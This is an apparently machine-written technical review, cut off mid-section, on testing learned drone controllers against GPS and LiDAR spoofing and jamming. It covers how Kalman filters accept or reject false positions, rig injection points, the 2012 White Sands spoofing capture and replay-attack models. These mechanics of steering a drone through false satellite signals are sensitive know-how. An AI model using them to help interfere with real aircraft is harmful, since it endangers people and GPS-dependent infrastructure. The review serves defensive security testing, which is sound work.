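# Testing learned drone controllers against GPS and LiDAR spoofing and jamming in hardware-in-the-loop simulation

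## How a drone uses GPS and LiDAR, and how tests feed it false data

A drone that flies without a pilot has to measure where it is and what is around it, and correct its motors many times a second. Outdoors, it usually gets its position from GPS, the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Other GNSS include Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou. Some drones also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Both sensors depend on signals from outside the aircraft, which other people can imitate or drown out. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones use GPS as their only navigation source for following waypoints, staying inside permitted areas and returning home.

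Security researchers therefore test drones by giving them false or missing sensor data, in simulators, on benches with real flight hardware, and in the air. They built these rigs for conventional autopilots, whose control rules engineers write and tune by hand. Other researchers have begun to hand some or all of the flying to learned policies, which are neural networks that turn observations into flight commands, usually after training by trial and error in simulation. Whether the existing rigs can test these networks too, and how faithful the simulation must be for the results to be valid, depends largely on where the false data enters and how much conventional software lies between that point and the network.

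### From satellite signal to motors

GPS consists of 24 or more satellites about 20,350 km up, each broadcasting its location and the time on its atomic clock. *How GPS Works*, a poster by the US National Coordination Office for Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing, gives the calculation that a receiver makes for each satellite:

distance = c × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the time of broadcast, t₂ the time of arrival and c the speed of light. The receiver finds the delay by shifting a stored copy of the satellite's code until it matches the incoming one. *Decoding the GPS Signal*, a lesson from the geodesy consortium UNAVCO, gives an example in which a shift of 70 milliseconds puts the satellite about 21,000 km away. Three such distances would fix a point in space if the receiver kept perfect time. But its clock is imperfect, and an error of one millisecond would put every distance off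 by 300 km. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite to solve for its clock error, as explained in *GPS*, an article in the surveying magazine GIM International.

The receiver sends the resulting position and velocity, with estimates of their accuracy, to the autopilot, the onboard computer and software that keep the drone in the air. PX4 and ArduPilot are two widely used open-source autopilots. PX4 often runs on a small circuit board called the Pixhawk. According to its documentation, PX4 starts using GPS only after the number of satellites, the reported error and a stationary drone's apparent drift have all stayed within set limits for a period.

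The autopilot steers by an estimate of the drone's position rather than the raw GPS position. A state estimator, usually an extended Kalman filter, produces this estimate by combining GPS with readings from the compass, the barometer and the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration. Between GPS readings, the filter predicts from the IMU data. It adds up the rotation rates to get the drone's attitude, uses the attitude to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down components, removes gravity, and adds up the result once for velocity and again for position. Errors add up too, and after a few seconds without correction they become too large to fly on, according to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, which describes an older filter on which the current one builds.

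When a GPS reading arrives, the filter corrects its prediction:

estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

or, in symbols,

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − h(x̂⁻))

The predicted state is x̂⁻ and the corrected state is x̂. The sensor's reading is z, and the function h converts a state into the reading the sensor should give. The filter is called "extended" because h and the equations of motion can be nonlinear, and it approximates them with straight lines. The difference in the outer brackets is the innovation, and the gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. For a single position coordinate, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, so the correction is larger when the prediction is uncertain or the sensor is precise.

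Suppose the filter predicts that the drone is 100 m north of its take-off point, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and GPS gives 102 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. Then P = 1, R = 4 and K = 1/5. The innovation is 2 m, and the new estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 2 = 100.4 m, with a variance of 0.8 instead of 1. In the full filter K is a matrix, and one GPS position also corrects velocity, tilt and gyroscope bias, because errors in these quantities tend to be correlated with errors in position. A false position that gets into the filter can therefore disturb these estimates too.

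Before applying a correction, the filter checks whether the innovation is plausible. In the example, the innovation's expected standard deviation is √(P + R), or about 2.2 m, so a 2 m difference is unremarkable. A reading of 200 m would be about 45 standard deviations from the prediction, and the filter would discard it. Autopilots set the limit as a number of standard deviations and log the ratio of the innovation to that limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter uses the reading when this ratio is below 1 and rejects it when the ratio is above 1.

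The filter does not reject GPS data indefinitely, because its own prediction drifts and, after a long disagreement, may well be the one at fault. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes how the filter then resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. PX4 has two modes. The default is designed for generally reliable satellite navigation, and resets to it if the drone has no other source of position. The second, for places where GPS may stay bad indefinitely, avoids resets as long as other position or velocity data remain. Neither mode can recognise bad GPS data at start-up, when the filter has nothing to compare it with, so PX4 relies on an operator to check the map. Adding a second receiver protects against loss of data much better than against false data, because PX4 uses one receiver at a time and switches when that one drops out or its fix degrades. Depending on the settings, the same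 false position can therefore shift the estimate slightly in one test and replace it outright in another, and a test report that gives only the drone's final path does not show which happened.

The estimate then goes to the controller. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a cascade of simple feedback loops. The position loop turns a position error into a desired velocity, and the velocity loop turns that into a desired tilt and thrust. Below them, one loop turns tilt into a rotation rate and another turns the rotation rate into a torque, which a final step, control allocation, divides among the motors. If the estimate jumps 5 m north while the drone hovers in place, every loop still works correctly, but the controller flies the drone 5 m south and the log shows it back where it should be.

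### From laser pulse to avoided obstacle

A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The light covers the distance twice, so the distance is c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light. A reflection from a wall 10 m away returns after about 67 billionths of a second. The distance and beam direction together give one point in space. Thousands of pulses give a point cloud, which shows the approximate shape of the surfaces around the drone in three dimensions.

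In a conventional system, the software usually turns the point cloud into an occupancy map, a grid of small cells marked free, occupied or unknown. A planner looks for a path through the free cells and passes target positions to the control loops. The map loses some detail. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* that it can mark a cell containing a thin obstacle as free, because many other beams pass through that cell.

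Their own drone has no such planner. The software divides the space around the drone into 3,200 directions, 4.5 degrees apart, and stores the distance to the nearest point in each, up to 10 m. Directions without points get a value between 10 and 20, depending on how far the sensor's recent field of view reached. A neural network takes these 3,200 numbers along with the drone's velocity, attitude and height, the network's last command and the direction of the goal. It outputs a desired thrust and desired rotation rates fifty times a second, and a PX4 autopilot carries them out. With this encoding, a false near point would replace the true distance in its direction, and a lost reflection would give the network the same input as open space.

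An estimation program on this drone also merges the point cloud with IMU data to estimate the drone's motion, and the software uses that estimate to align earlier scans with the current one. False LiDAR data could therefore reach the network as an obstacle, an error in velocity or height, or both. A test that alters only the 3,200 distances would miss errors that come through the motion estimate.

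### Spoofing and jamming

GPS signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and civil ones carry no proof of origin. Christina Clausnitzer of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in a briefing recorded in the FAA's *GPS Interference*, explained that this makes them easy to overpower and fake, and that most devices accept what they receive without checking it. Under the FAA's definitions, reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), jamming signals keep a receiver from picking up or following the real GNSS signals but do not imitate them. Spoofing signals resemble the real ones, so the receiver may follow them and compute a false position or time. Drone researchers also use "spoofing" more loosely, for false values that they write into the software that handles the receiver's output, without transmitting any signal.

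The same distinction applies to LiDAR. Spoofing produces points where there is no surface, or puts a real surface at the wrong distance. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of sensor spoofing against cars, drones and ground robots, gives the example of a car that brakes hard on a motorway because it mistakes false laser points for an obstacle. Jamming makes real reflections go missing or disappear in noise.

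Xu, Han and colleagues leave jamming out of their review because it gives an attacker little control over the vehicle and is generally easy to notice. That is a fair reason to omit it from a catalogue of attacks, but a weaker one to omit it from tests of a controller. Engineers give a conventional autopilot explicit fallback rules for when a sensor stops providing data, but a neural network may never have encountered that situation in training.

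### Two places for a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by flying it in simulation, scoring the result and adjusting the network to raise the score. The trained policy can send commands to a conventional autopilot or replace the autopilot's control loops.

Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, place their learned network above the built-in controller of a commercial DJI drone. The network receives a depth image, the offset from the drone to its goal, the turning rates and the heading error. It outputs a forward velocity, a vertical velocity and a yaw rate, which the built-in controller carries out. Training rewarded the network for nearing the goal and penalized it for coming close to obstacles or giving jerky commands. Because the network doesn't control the motors directly, it could transfer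 from a simulated drone of 0.75 kg to a real one more than ten times as heavy.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes 15 numbers describing the drone's state and outputs four motor commands. It replaces PX4's position, velocity, attitude and rate loops, as well as the control allocation. The rest of PX4 stays in place, and the pilot can switch back to the ordinary controllers in flight. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate teacher network for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then condensed them all into one policy with 2,084 parameters. That policy flew ten different real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. PX4's *Neural Network Control* now lists both RAPTOR and a general-purpose neural module as experimental.

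Many systems fall in between. Eschmann and colleagues note that most neural controllers for quadrotors output total thrust and rotation rates and leave motor control to a lower-level loop. The LiDAR policy of Xu, Wu and colleagues works this way.

A drone still uses a state estimator when a learned network replaces its control loops. In *VLN on the Fly*, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) flew RAPTOR under a conventional path planner, and PX4's Kalman filter supplied the position. If such a drone flew on GPS, a false reading would have to pass the filter's plausibility check before it could affect the network. These flights give no direct evidence on that, because their position data did not come from GPS. Tayar's and Hegre's teams used motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, Dutta and colleagues used onboard cameras and an IMU, and Xu, Wu and colleagues used LiDAR and an IMU.

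The security literature has a similar gap. In 2022, before PX4 had a neural flight mode, Xu, Han and colleagues classified attacks by how false data moves through separate stages of perception, planning and control. They excluded systems in which one network turns sensor data into commands, because they considered these mostly academic and not ready for commercial use.

### Which parts of a test are real

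In a software-in-the-loop (SITL) test, the autopilot's code runs on an ordinary computer against simulated sensors and physics. In a hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) test, at least one real component runs in real time against a simulated world. For PX4, that component is the flight controller board. Other rigs use a real GPS receiver, and the two kinds of rig test quite different things. In a mixed-reality test, a real drone flies indoors under tracking cameras while a simulator supplies some of its sensor readings.

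| Test | Autopilot | Sensors | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SITL | Code on an ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated |
| HITL with autopilot board | Real board and firmware | Simulated | Simulated |
| HITL with GPS receiver | Real or simulated | Real receiver, artificial signal | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real board and firmware | Partly real, partly simulated | Real |

PX4's documentation gives conflicting accounts of whether SITL or simulation on the board runs more of the flight code. According to *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)*, the board runs its normal firmware but starts no real sensors, the simulated data enters at a different point than in SITL, and some core modules skip part of their usual work, so SITL executes more of the standard code. According to *Hardware Simulation*, simulation on the board exercises more of the flight code and can reveal faults that don't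 appear on a desktop computer. The first page probably refers to standard modules and the second to everything specific to the board. The skipped work is worth checking in a test with false GPS data, because the module that handles incoming sensor data is among those affected.

The board matters for a learned policy mainly because it limits computing time and memory. Hegre and colleagues' network had to fit into 50 KB of working memory, and a complete control cycle took about 138 microseconds on a board that delivers new rotation data 650 times a second. SITL on a fast computer cannot show whether a larger network would keep up on the board. PX4 can run the whole simulation on the flight controller, but it then simulates only GPS and the basic flight sensors, so a LiDAR test needs an external simulator.

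These tests follow no common standard. Sharifi and colleagues, writing about jamming, say the field still lacks shared testbeds and metrics.

### Four injection points

What a test examines depends on the kind of rig and on the injection point, the place in the chain where the false data goes in.

1. **Radio or light signal.** The tester transmits to a real receiver or shines light into a real LiDAR, as in open-air spoofing tests. Everything behind the sensor has to deal with the consequences. What remains untested is mostly breadth: other sensor models, other surroundings, and the many repetitions that a simulator makes cheap.
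2. **Sensor message.** The tester replaces the receiver's reported position or the LiDAR's point cloud. The autopilot's quality checks, estimator and controller all still take part. The test cannot establish whether any real signal would have made the sensor produce that message, with those accuracy figures attached.
3. **State estimate.** The tester overwrites the estimator's output. This bypasses the plausibility check, so the test leaves open whether the filter would have thrown the reading out. It can also create states that a working filter would hardly produce, such as a position that jumps while velocity and tilt stay exactly as they were.
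4. **Policy observation.** The tester changes the numbers that enter the network. All the sensing and estimation before that point goes untested, and so does the question whether an outsider could cause such a change at all. In return the test isolates the network's own response.

That response depends heavily on how the designers encoded the observation, so the same false position can be a different test for different networks. The policy of Dutta and colleagues receives the full offset to the goal, so a 5 m position error appears as a 5 m error in its input at any range. Xu, Wu and colleagues give their policy only the direction to the goal, so a 5 m sideways error turns that direction by about 3 degrees when the goal is 100 m away and by about 27 degrees when it is 10 m away.

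A learned policy also makes a crash on a rig harder to interpret. Eschmann and colleagues observe that such policies are known to break down under small differences between simulation and reality, even without an attacker. If a policy crashes on false GPS data, the cause may be the false data, a flaw in the rig, or both, and only a flight on the same rig without false data can begin to separate these. Even a successful flight without false data can mislead. Hegre and colleagues tested a position controller that, unlike a conventional one, sends its output straight to the motors. The simulated and real drones largely agreed in position and velocity, but their motor commands differed more, probably because the simulation had the motors' reaction times wrong.

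## GPS spoofing of real drones and receivers

On 19 June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, making a small helicopter drone that was hovering on autopilot about 620 m away leave its position. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration of commandeering a drone by GPS spoofing. Few such field results exist, and a simulator should be able to reproduce them before anyone relies on it to test a new controller.

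### The test at White Sands

The drone was a Hornet Mini, about five feet long and weighing about 10 pounds. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from the university's wireless research group, WNCG, puts its price at $80,000 and says police forces used it. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Drone Hack* (2012) that they flew it exactly as sold. Its extended Kalman filter combined readings from an altimeter, magnetometer, IMU and civil GPS receiver, a design similar to that of today's open-source autopilots.

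The ground controller commanded the drone to hover at about 60 feet (50 in WNCG's account), and the autopilot held it there using genuine GPS signals. The team then sent false radio signals into the receiver through its antenna. These closely matched the genuine signals, and the receiver switched to them at once. The team then made the receiver report a false movement. As the filter's estimate drifted away from the hover point, the controller flew the drone in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations the false movement was a climb, and the drone dropped. WNCG reports that a safety pilot took over just before it hit the ground.

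The Hornet Mini ignored the height reported by GPS and measured its height only with the altimeter. Its filter did use GPS vertical velocity, however, to predict the height between altimeter readings:

predicted height = last estimated height + vertical velocity × time step

Suppose a drone is hovering while GPS reports a climb of 2 m/s. If the altimeter corrects the height estimate ten times a second with a gain of 0.1, each prediction adds 0.2 m of false height and each correction removes a tenth of the error, so the estimate settles 1.8 m too high. These numbers are invented, but a false velocity can bias the height estimate in this way even when the altimeter is accurate. On a drone built like this one, a simulated attack that changed only the GPS height would have no effect, while one that changed the vertical velocity could bring the drone down.

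The test also broke the autopilot's feedback loop. Normally, when the drone moves to correct an error, GPS measures the movement and the controller stops correcting. A receiver locked onto false signals reports the movement encoded in those signals, whatever the drone does. Shepard and colleagues explain that the spoofer's operator then has to close the loop, and needs to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time.

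A simulator can easily misrepresent how a spoofed position responds to the drone's movement. If it adds a constant 5 m to the drone's true northward position, the drone flies 5 m south, the reading returns to the expected value and the drone stops. If the simulated receiver instead keeps reporting a point 5 m north of the hover position, flying south doesn't change the reading, so the controller keeps flying the drone south until the filter rejects the data, a failsafe takes over or the drone hits something. Both tests start with the same 5 m error, so describing a test only as a "5 m offset" leaves unclear which one was run.

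Conditions at White Sands favoured the spoofer. The team owned the drone, knew where it was, had it hover low over an open basin and had already rehearsed in the university's football stadium. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), a report on the drone's manufacturer, describes the result as a takeover of an unprotected drone "in ideal conditions". In a statement to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that July, the drone industry said that spoofing was feasible against a low, hovering aircraft with minimal safeguards but much more difficult in the real world. The objection about hovering is fair, since a spoofer has to track a moving target, but the one about safeguards is weaker because buyers of the drone got the same safeguards.

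Even in these conditions the team controlled the drone only briefly, though in all three dimensions. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because steering requires a model of how the autopilot reacts and an estimate of where it is trying to go. The group's longer paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity, which is a weaker condition than dictating where it flies. The paper studies control after capture mainly by simulating the drone and the spoofer together, and describes the control shown in the field as rudimentary.

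The safety pilot also limits what simulator designers can learn from the flights. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) describes the drone as "plummeting to the ground", but in the 2012 account the pilot saved it. The flights therefore show how the autopilot first responded to the false signals, but not whether it would have recovered with more height and no pilot.

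### Commercial drones in a chamber

Ten years later, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, asked whether spoofing alone could steer popular commercial drones without crashing them. They tested DJI and Autel models in a controlled chamber. The false data again entered as radio signals at the antenna, and an operator could change the simulated trajectory during the test. The drones were vulnerable, but complete control required careful adjustment of the signals in real time. This agrees with the Texas team's findings on a different kind of aircraft.

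Sathaye and colleagues tried some strategies meant to work on any drone and others designed for particular models. They needed both, which suggests that a result on one autopilot doesn't automatically transfer to another. Flight software is one likely reason, and the team also points to onboard vision sensors and other navigation aids. If a drone's cameras can measure its movement over the ground, it can check a false GPS velocity against that measurement, but how much this helps depends on how the manufacturer weights the two. DJI does not publish its flight software, so outsiders have to infer the weighting from the drone's behaviour. A simulator running PX4 can show how PX4 reacts, but it can't replace tests on a DJI drone.

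Drones from a single manufacturer can differ too, at least when they lose GPS. According to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, an article for pilots, a DJI drone without usable GPS or working vision sensors switches to a mode in which it cannot brake or hold its position, so it drifts with the wind. The switch takes about 3 seconds on some models and 11 on others. In a 5 m/s wind, a drone can drift 40 m during that 8-second difference, so two models that start the same jamming test side by side could end it in quite different places.

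Most other tests on real drones have covered an even narrower range of flight. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) tabulates earlier experiments and describes the conditions of five from 2018 to 2020. In all five, the target was hovering, loitering, stationary or on the ground, and three took place indoors. This leaves little field evidence on drones flying fast between obstacles, where a learned policy would be most useful and a false velocity would do the most damage.

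### Why researchers rarely broadcast

This shortage exists mainly because broadcasting false GPS signals outdoors is usually illegal. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 forbids people to transmit without authorisation or to interfere deliberately with authorised signals, even if they own the land and the drone. Most other countries have similar rules.

A false GPS signal that spreads beyond the test site could endanger other people by disrupting equipment they rely on, including equipment unrelated to aviation. The industry statement to the House hearing noted that airliners increasingly use GPS to find runways, and that cars and phones also depend on it. Shepard and colleagues add that communications networks, financial trading centres and the power grid get their timing from GPS.

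Researchers have three main lawful substitutes, and each changes what they can measure. An authorised test range comes closest to real conditions. The Texas team could use White Sands because the Department of Homeland Security had invited researchers to a series of over-the-air tests there, on condition that the team brought its own people, equipment and drone. But a range offers only a few days of flying, and the tests need a safety pilot.

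A shielded chamber keeps the false signals in and the real satellite signals out. In the open air, both reach the receiver's antenna, and the receiver has to lock onto one or the other. A chamber test reproduces this only if the tester generates both sets of signals. The walls also limit how far and how fast a drone can fly.

The third option is to connect a signal generator to the receiver's antenna socket by cable. No signal is broadcast, and the tester can repeat the same scenario exactly as needed. But the cable bypasses the antenna, so the test leaves out the direction each signal arrives from, reflections from buildings, and the way a tilting drone blocks part of the sky. The setup must be adapted to test defences that compare directions of arrival.

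Many studies use no radio signals. ASSURE's *A44 Final Report* (2021), a university study of GPS dropouts, jamming and spoofing, took a significant part of its test data from simulated flights.

Shepard and colleagues suggested making laboratory tests a condition of flying. A navigation system would pass if it detected or was unaffected by the attack in each of four standard scenarios. The requirement would have applied to non-recreational civil drones of more than 18 pounds, so it would have exempted the 10-pound drone they had just brought down.

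### False measurements on a real aircraft

In *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks*, Iudice, Pascarella and colleagues (2024) tested false GNSS data in flight without transmitting anything. They used a TECNAM P-92, a light aeroplane that the Italian Aerospace Research Centre had converted into a flying testbed. A real receiver on board tracked GPS, Galileo and BeiDou satellites, and software altered its measurements before they reached an experimental navigation unit.

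This injection point lies between the radio signal and the finished position message. The altered data were the measured distance to each satellite and the strength of each signal. The navigation unit still had to calculate a position from these measurements, combine them with inertial and air data, and exclude any satellites it identified as faulty. Injecting a finished position message would have bypassed the satellite-by-satellite check.

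For a replay attack, in which a transmitter rebroadcasts genuine signals, the simulator adds to each satellite distance the length of the detour and the delay inside the transmitter:

added distance = (d₁ + d₂ − d₀) + c × Δt

Here d₁ is the distance from the satellite to the replay site, d₂ is the distance from the replay site to the aircraft, d₀ is the direct distance from the satellite to the aircraft, and Δt is the delay inside the transmitter. The full model also subtracts a term for spoofers that can predict part of the satellite's message, which a replay attack does not do.

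Because the satellites are so far away, the expression in brackets is very nearly d₂ × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the satellite and the replay site as seen from the aircraft. If the site is 4.5 km away, the detour adds nothing for a satellite directly behind it, 4.5 km for one at right angles to it and 9 km for one on the opposite side of the sky. These errors differ between satellites but are consistent with a single position, that of the antenna that picked up the signals. Every replayed signal also shares the last leg and the internal delay, and the receiver treats this shared part as an error in its own clock. A receiver that accepts all the signals will therefore report the antenna's position wherever the aircraft flies, which breaks the feedback loop as the false signals at White Sands did.

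The model treats jamming as a loss of signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of a satellite's signal relative to the background noise. In simplified form, the fraction that remains is

G = (1 − β) / (1 + I)

where I is the total interference divided by the receiver's noise, and β is the share of the time for which the receiver shuts off its input to protect itself from strong pulses. If the interference is as strong as the noise and the receiver never shuts off, I = 1 and β = 0, and the ratio falls by half. Spoofing enters the same formula, because a false signal also acts as noise for the real one.

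Iudice and colleagues first ran the simulator in fast time, with both the aircraft and its sensors simulated. A ten-minute run included a minute of continuous interference, 40 seconds of spoofing and 10 seconds of pulsed interference. All three reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and spoofing reduced it markedly. The pulsed sources were much more powerful than the continuous one but had about the same effect, because they were off most of the time.

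A separate fast-time test looked at what spoofing did to the measured distances when the receiver used two frequencies. Such a receiver combines the two measurements to cancel the delay that signals pick up in the upper atmosphere. For the pair in this test, the combination is roughly

distance = 2.26 × (first frequency) − 1.26 × (second frequency)

If spoofing adds the same error to the distances measured on both frequencies, the combined distance is wrong by that amount. If it affects only the first frequency, the combination more than doubles the error. In the simulator, a false signal can shift a measurement only while its delay is shorter than one element of the satellite's code, and these elements are shorter on the second frequency. As the delay grew, the false signal stopped shifting the second frequency's measurement, and the combined error changed sharply. About 10 seconds into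 the 40-second attack, it stopped shifting the first frequency's measurement too, and the error disappeared.

A tester who wrote false positions by hand would be unlikely to think of an error that changes sharply and then disappears while the spoofer is still transmitting. It is less certain that a real receiver would behave this way, because after losing a signal it would search again and might find the false one. The rule about code length does not cover that case.

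In the flight tests, the software simulated a spoofer and a jammer on the roof of a building near the aircraft's path. Each became active when the aircraft came within about 4.5 km. The spoofing was a replay attack that lasted almost three minutes, and the distance it added changed as the aircraft moved relative to the building. The jamming lasted more than two minutes and was strong enough to overload the simulated receiver input. The receiver lost all satellites until the aircraft flew out of range.

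The navigation unit did not control the aircraft, which made the test safe but open-loop. The aeroplane would have flown the same path with the simulator switched off, whereas at White Sands the drone's reaction to the false data changed what happened next. The published results include the altered distances and signal strengths, but not the resulting position error or whether the unit excluded the false satellites. The flights therefore confirm that the simulator can run in real time on real data, but they do not test its predictions against a real spoofed receiver. Iudice and colleagues leave modelling of the radio signal itself for later work.

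### Real receivers in a closed loop

*Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (Ahmed, Bates and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAND, a closed-loop testbed at Stanford for satellites that navigate by GNSS. A simulator calculates the spacecraft's true motion, and a signal generator produces the radio signals that an antenna on that trajectory would receive. Real receivers process the signals and pass their measurements to the navigation and control software, which can run on computers equivalent to those used in flight. When the software commands a manoeuvre, the simulator updates the motion and the generated signals change to match.

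Ahmed and colleagues did not use GRAND to study spoofing, but their work is useful here because it compares real receivers with a software substitute. The team also built an emulator that produces GPS measurements with errors from the atmosphere, the clocks and thermal noise. It delivers them through the same interface as the real receivers, so a tester can switch between the two by changing one setting. The emulator runs faster than real time, so it suits large numbers of tests. The hardware adds clock behaviour, disturbances while a receiver locks onto a signal, and message delays, which software reproduces only to a limited extent. Across the whole project, which also covered cameras, the team reports that software and hardware tests agreed and that it could explain the deviations.

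That agreement applies to normal operation and may not hold during a spoofing attack. An emulator can match a receiver closely when the signals are clean and still fail to reproduce its behavior when spoofed signals compete with real ones. A tester could check this by using the same switch between software and hardware to run one spoofing scenario through both and compare the messages that reach the autopilot.

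Adapting GRAND's rig to a drone would take more than a different trajectory. Its simulator sends the true motion to the signal generator ten times a second, and the generator interpolates between updates. This works for a satellite on a smooth orbit, but a quadrotor's acceleration can change considerably within a tenth of a second. The rig would also need to generate genuine signals that follow the drone's true motion and false ones that follow the attacker's chosen path. Ahmed and colleagues note that commercial signal simulators do not normally accept live feedback from manoeuvres, so the feedback loop would probably take custom work.

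### What a receiver does under interference

*SemperFi* (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, 2022) attributes the extra behaviour of a real receiver to how it tracks satellite signals. Once the receiver has matched a satellite's code, it tracks the match continuously, and if tracking fails, it has to search for the signal again.

Crude spoofing usually makes the receiver lose lock, and its position then jumps. During the gap, the autopilot's filter runs on inertial data, and it may reject the distant position that follows. In a more sophisticated takeover, like the one at White Sands, the receiver keeps supplying data without a break and the early errors are small. A simulator that overwrites the position but leaves the satellite count, accuracy figures and timing unchanged combines the jump of a crude attack with the clean signal quality of a sophisticated one.

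The longer GPS is interrupted, the worse the filter's position estimate becomes. An uncorrected acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 m/s², that is about 0.2 m after 3 seconds and 3 m after 11. The filter's uncertainty also grows, so it accepts a larger disagreement between its prediction and GPS when the signal returns. A false position that fails the plausibility check after a short interruption could therefore pass it after a long one. To reproduce this effect, a simulator needs realistic recovery times, which testers can get by recording real receivers in a chamber or on a cable.

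Quality flags can also determine whether an attack works. A receiver that is performing poorly may report fewer satellites or a larger expected error, and a tester who invents a position message has to invent these figures too.

SemperFi is a defence built into the receiver. It works because spoofing usually drowns out the real signals without removing them. If the autopilot's filter detects a disagreement between GPS and the inertial sensors, SemperFi treats the signal it is tracking as false. If the filter detects no disagreement but the receiver detects a second set of signals, the drone makes a short manoeuvre that the attacker cannot predict. False signals will not reflect that movement, so they will disagree with the inertial sensors. The receiver then reconstructs the false signal, subtracts it from what the antenna received and searches what remains for the real one.

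Sathaye and colleagues tested the design with simulators, real drones and recorded spoofing signals. In many scenarios it identified the false signals with manoeuvres of less than 100 m and recovered the true position within 0.54 seconds on a small onboard computer. The recovered position was in most cases accurate to within 20 m, which is enough to stop a drone from being led away but not to guide it between trees. The design assumes that the drone's other sensors can be trusted, and it does not address jamming.

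The manoeuvre could cause trouble for a learned policy that is steering the drone. Something has to override the policy for up to 100 m of flight, and the policy then has to resume from a position and speed that its own commands did not produce. Testing this needs a rig with both real and spoofed radio signals and a drone that responds to its own controller. A false position message would not be enough, because it contains no real signal for the receiver to recover.

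## False GPS and LiDAR messages in software simulators

In most software simulators, a tester can falsify only messages, because the simulated drone has no antenna or receiver. In *Simulation of Sensor Spoofing Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Pekaric, Arnold and Felderer (2023) used false messages to attack both GPS and LiDAR on a simulated drone. Their study is one of the few to cover both sensors.

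### Two sensors in one simulator

Pekaric and colleagues worked in Gazebo, an open-source simulator that calculates how a robot moves and what its sensors would measure. Programs on such a robot often communicate through ROS (Robot Operating System), which is mainly a message-passing system. One program publishes readings on a named channel, called a topic, and any program that needs them subscribes to it. Autopilots exchange messages with ground stations and onboard computers through a separate protocol, MAVLink. The team exploited weaknesses in ROS and MAVLink to add malicious processes to the drone's software. These processes sent messages with arbitrary values to the GPS and LiDAR topics.

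They ran several spoofing and jamming scenarios and found that the false messages could change values the drone relied on and potentially crash it. They offer this as proof that a simulator can reproduce certain kinds of attack. It does not show how easily an outsider could crash a real drone.

Engineers had long used simulators to look for crashes, but rarely to test security. Pekaric and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the level of abstraction. A GPS spoofer acts on radio waves, but Gazebo's simulated GPS does not model them. It takes the drone's true position from the physics calculation, adds noise and publishes the result. The simulated LiDAR measures the distance along each beam to the nearest surface in the virtual world, and has no light detector that a second laser could fool. The tester therefore has to start with the sensor's message, the first stage that exists both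 in the simulator and on a real drone.

In *False data injection attacks on unmanned aerial vehicles used for package delivery*, Umrani, Butler and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to parcel drones. Their testbed at University College Cork, which they presented in November 2024, combined PX4, Gazebo and ROS. They attacked the drone's navigation and obstacle avoidance, and found that malicious programs could join the system and generate false data about the drone's position and surroundings. They concluded that delivery drones need software that detects such attacks in real time.

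A false GPS message goes to the state estimator, which compares it with a prediction and may reject it. False LiDAR points usually go to a separate mapping or planning program, which checks them only if its developer included a check. The term "position" is also ambiguous, because a ROS program can read either the GPS receiver's position or the estimator's. A test must forge the receiver's position to exercise the estimator's plausibility check, since forging the estimator's position bypasses it.

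The tester also has to stop the genuine sensor's messages. The *UAV Attack Dataset* contains simulated flights of several types of drone, with and without GPS spoofing. The drones run PX4 in Gazebo and fly a survey of about 20 minutes over a university. When the attack starts, the normal GPS messages stop, and Gazebo sends the autopilot false ones for 30 seconds.

If a malicious program merely added its own messages to the genuine ones, the filter would receive the two alternately. Suppose a drone is stationary at 0 m, the false position is 5 m and the filter's gain stays at 0.2. The estimate would settle into swinging between about 2.2 m and 2.8 m, which is roughly half the error the tester intended. A single spoofed receiver would be unlikely to produce positions that alternate like this.

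### A simulator built around the radio link

Older work started from simulating radio communication. *UAVSim* (Javaid, Sun and Alam, 2013) introduced a simulator built at the University of Toledo on OMNeT++, a program for simulating computer networks. The simulator treats drones as nodes that exchange data packets by radio. It models how radio signals spread and moves the drones by "mobility models", which are rules for how a node changes position. Gazebo, by contrast, simulates flight in detail but does not simulate radio.

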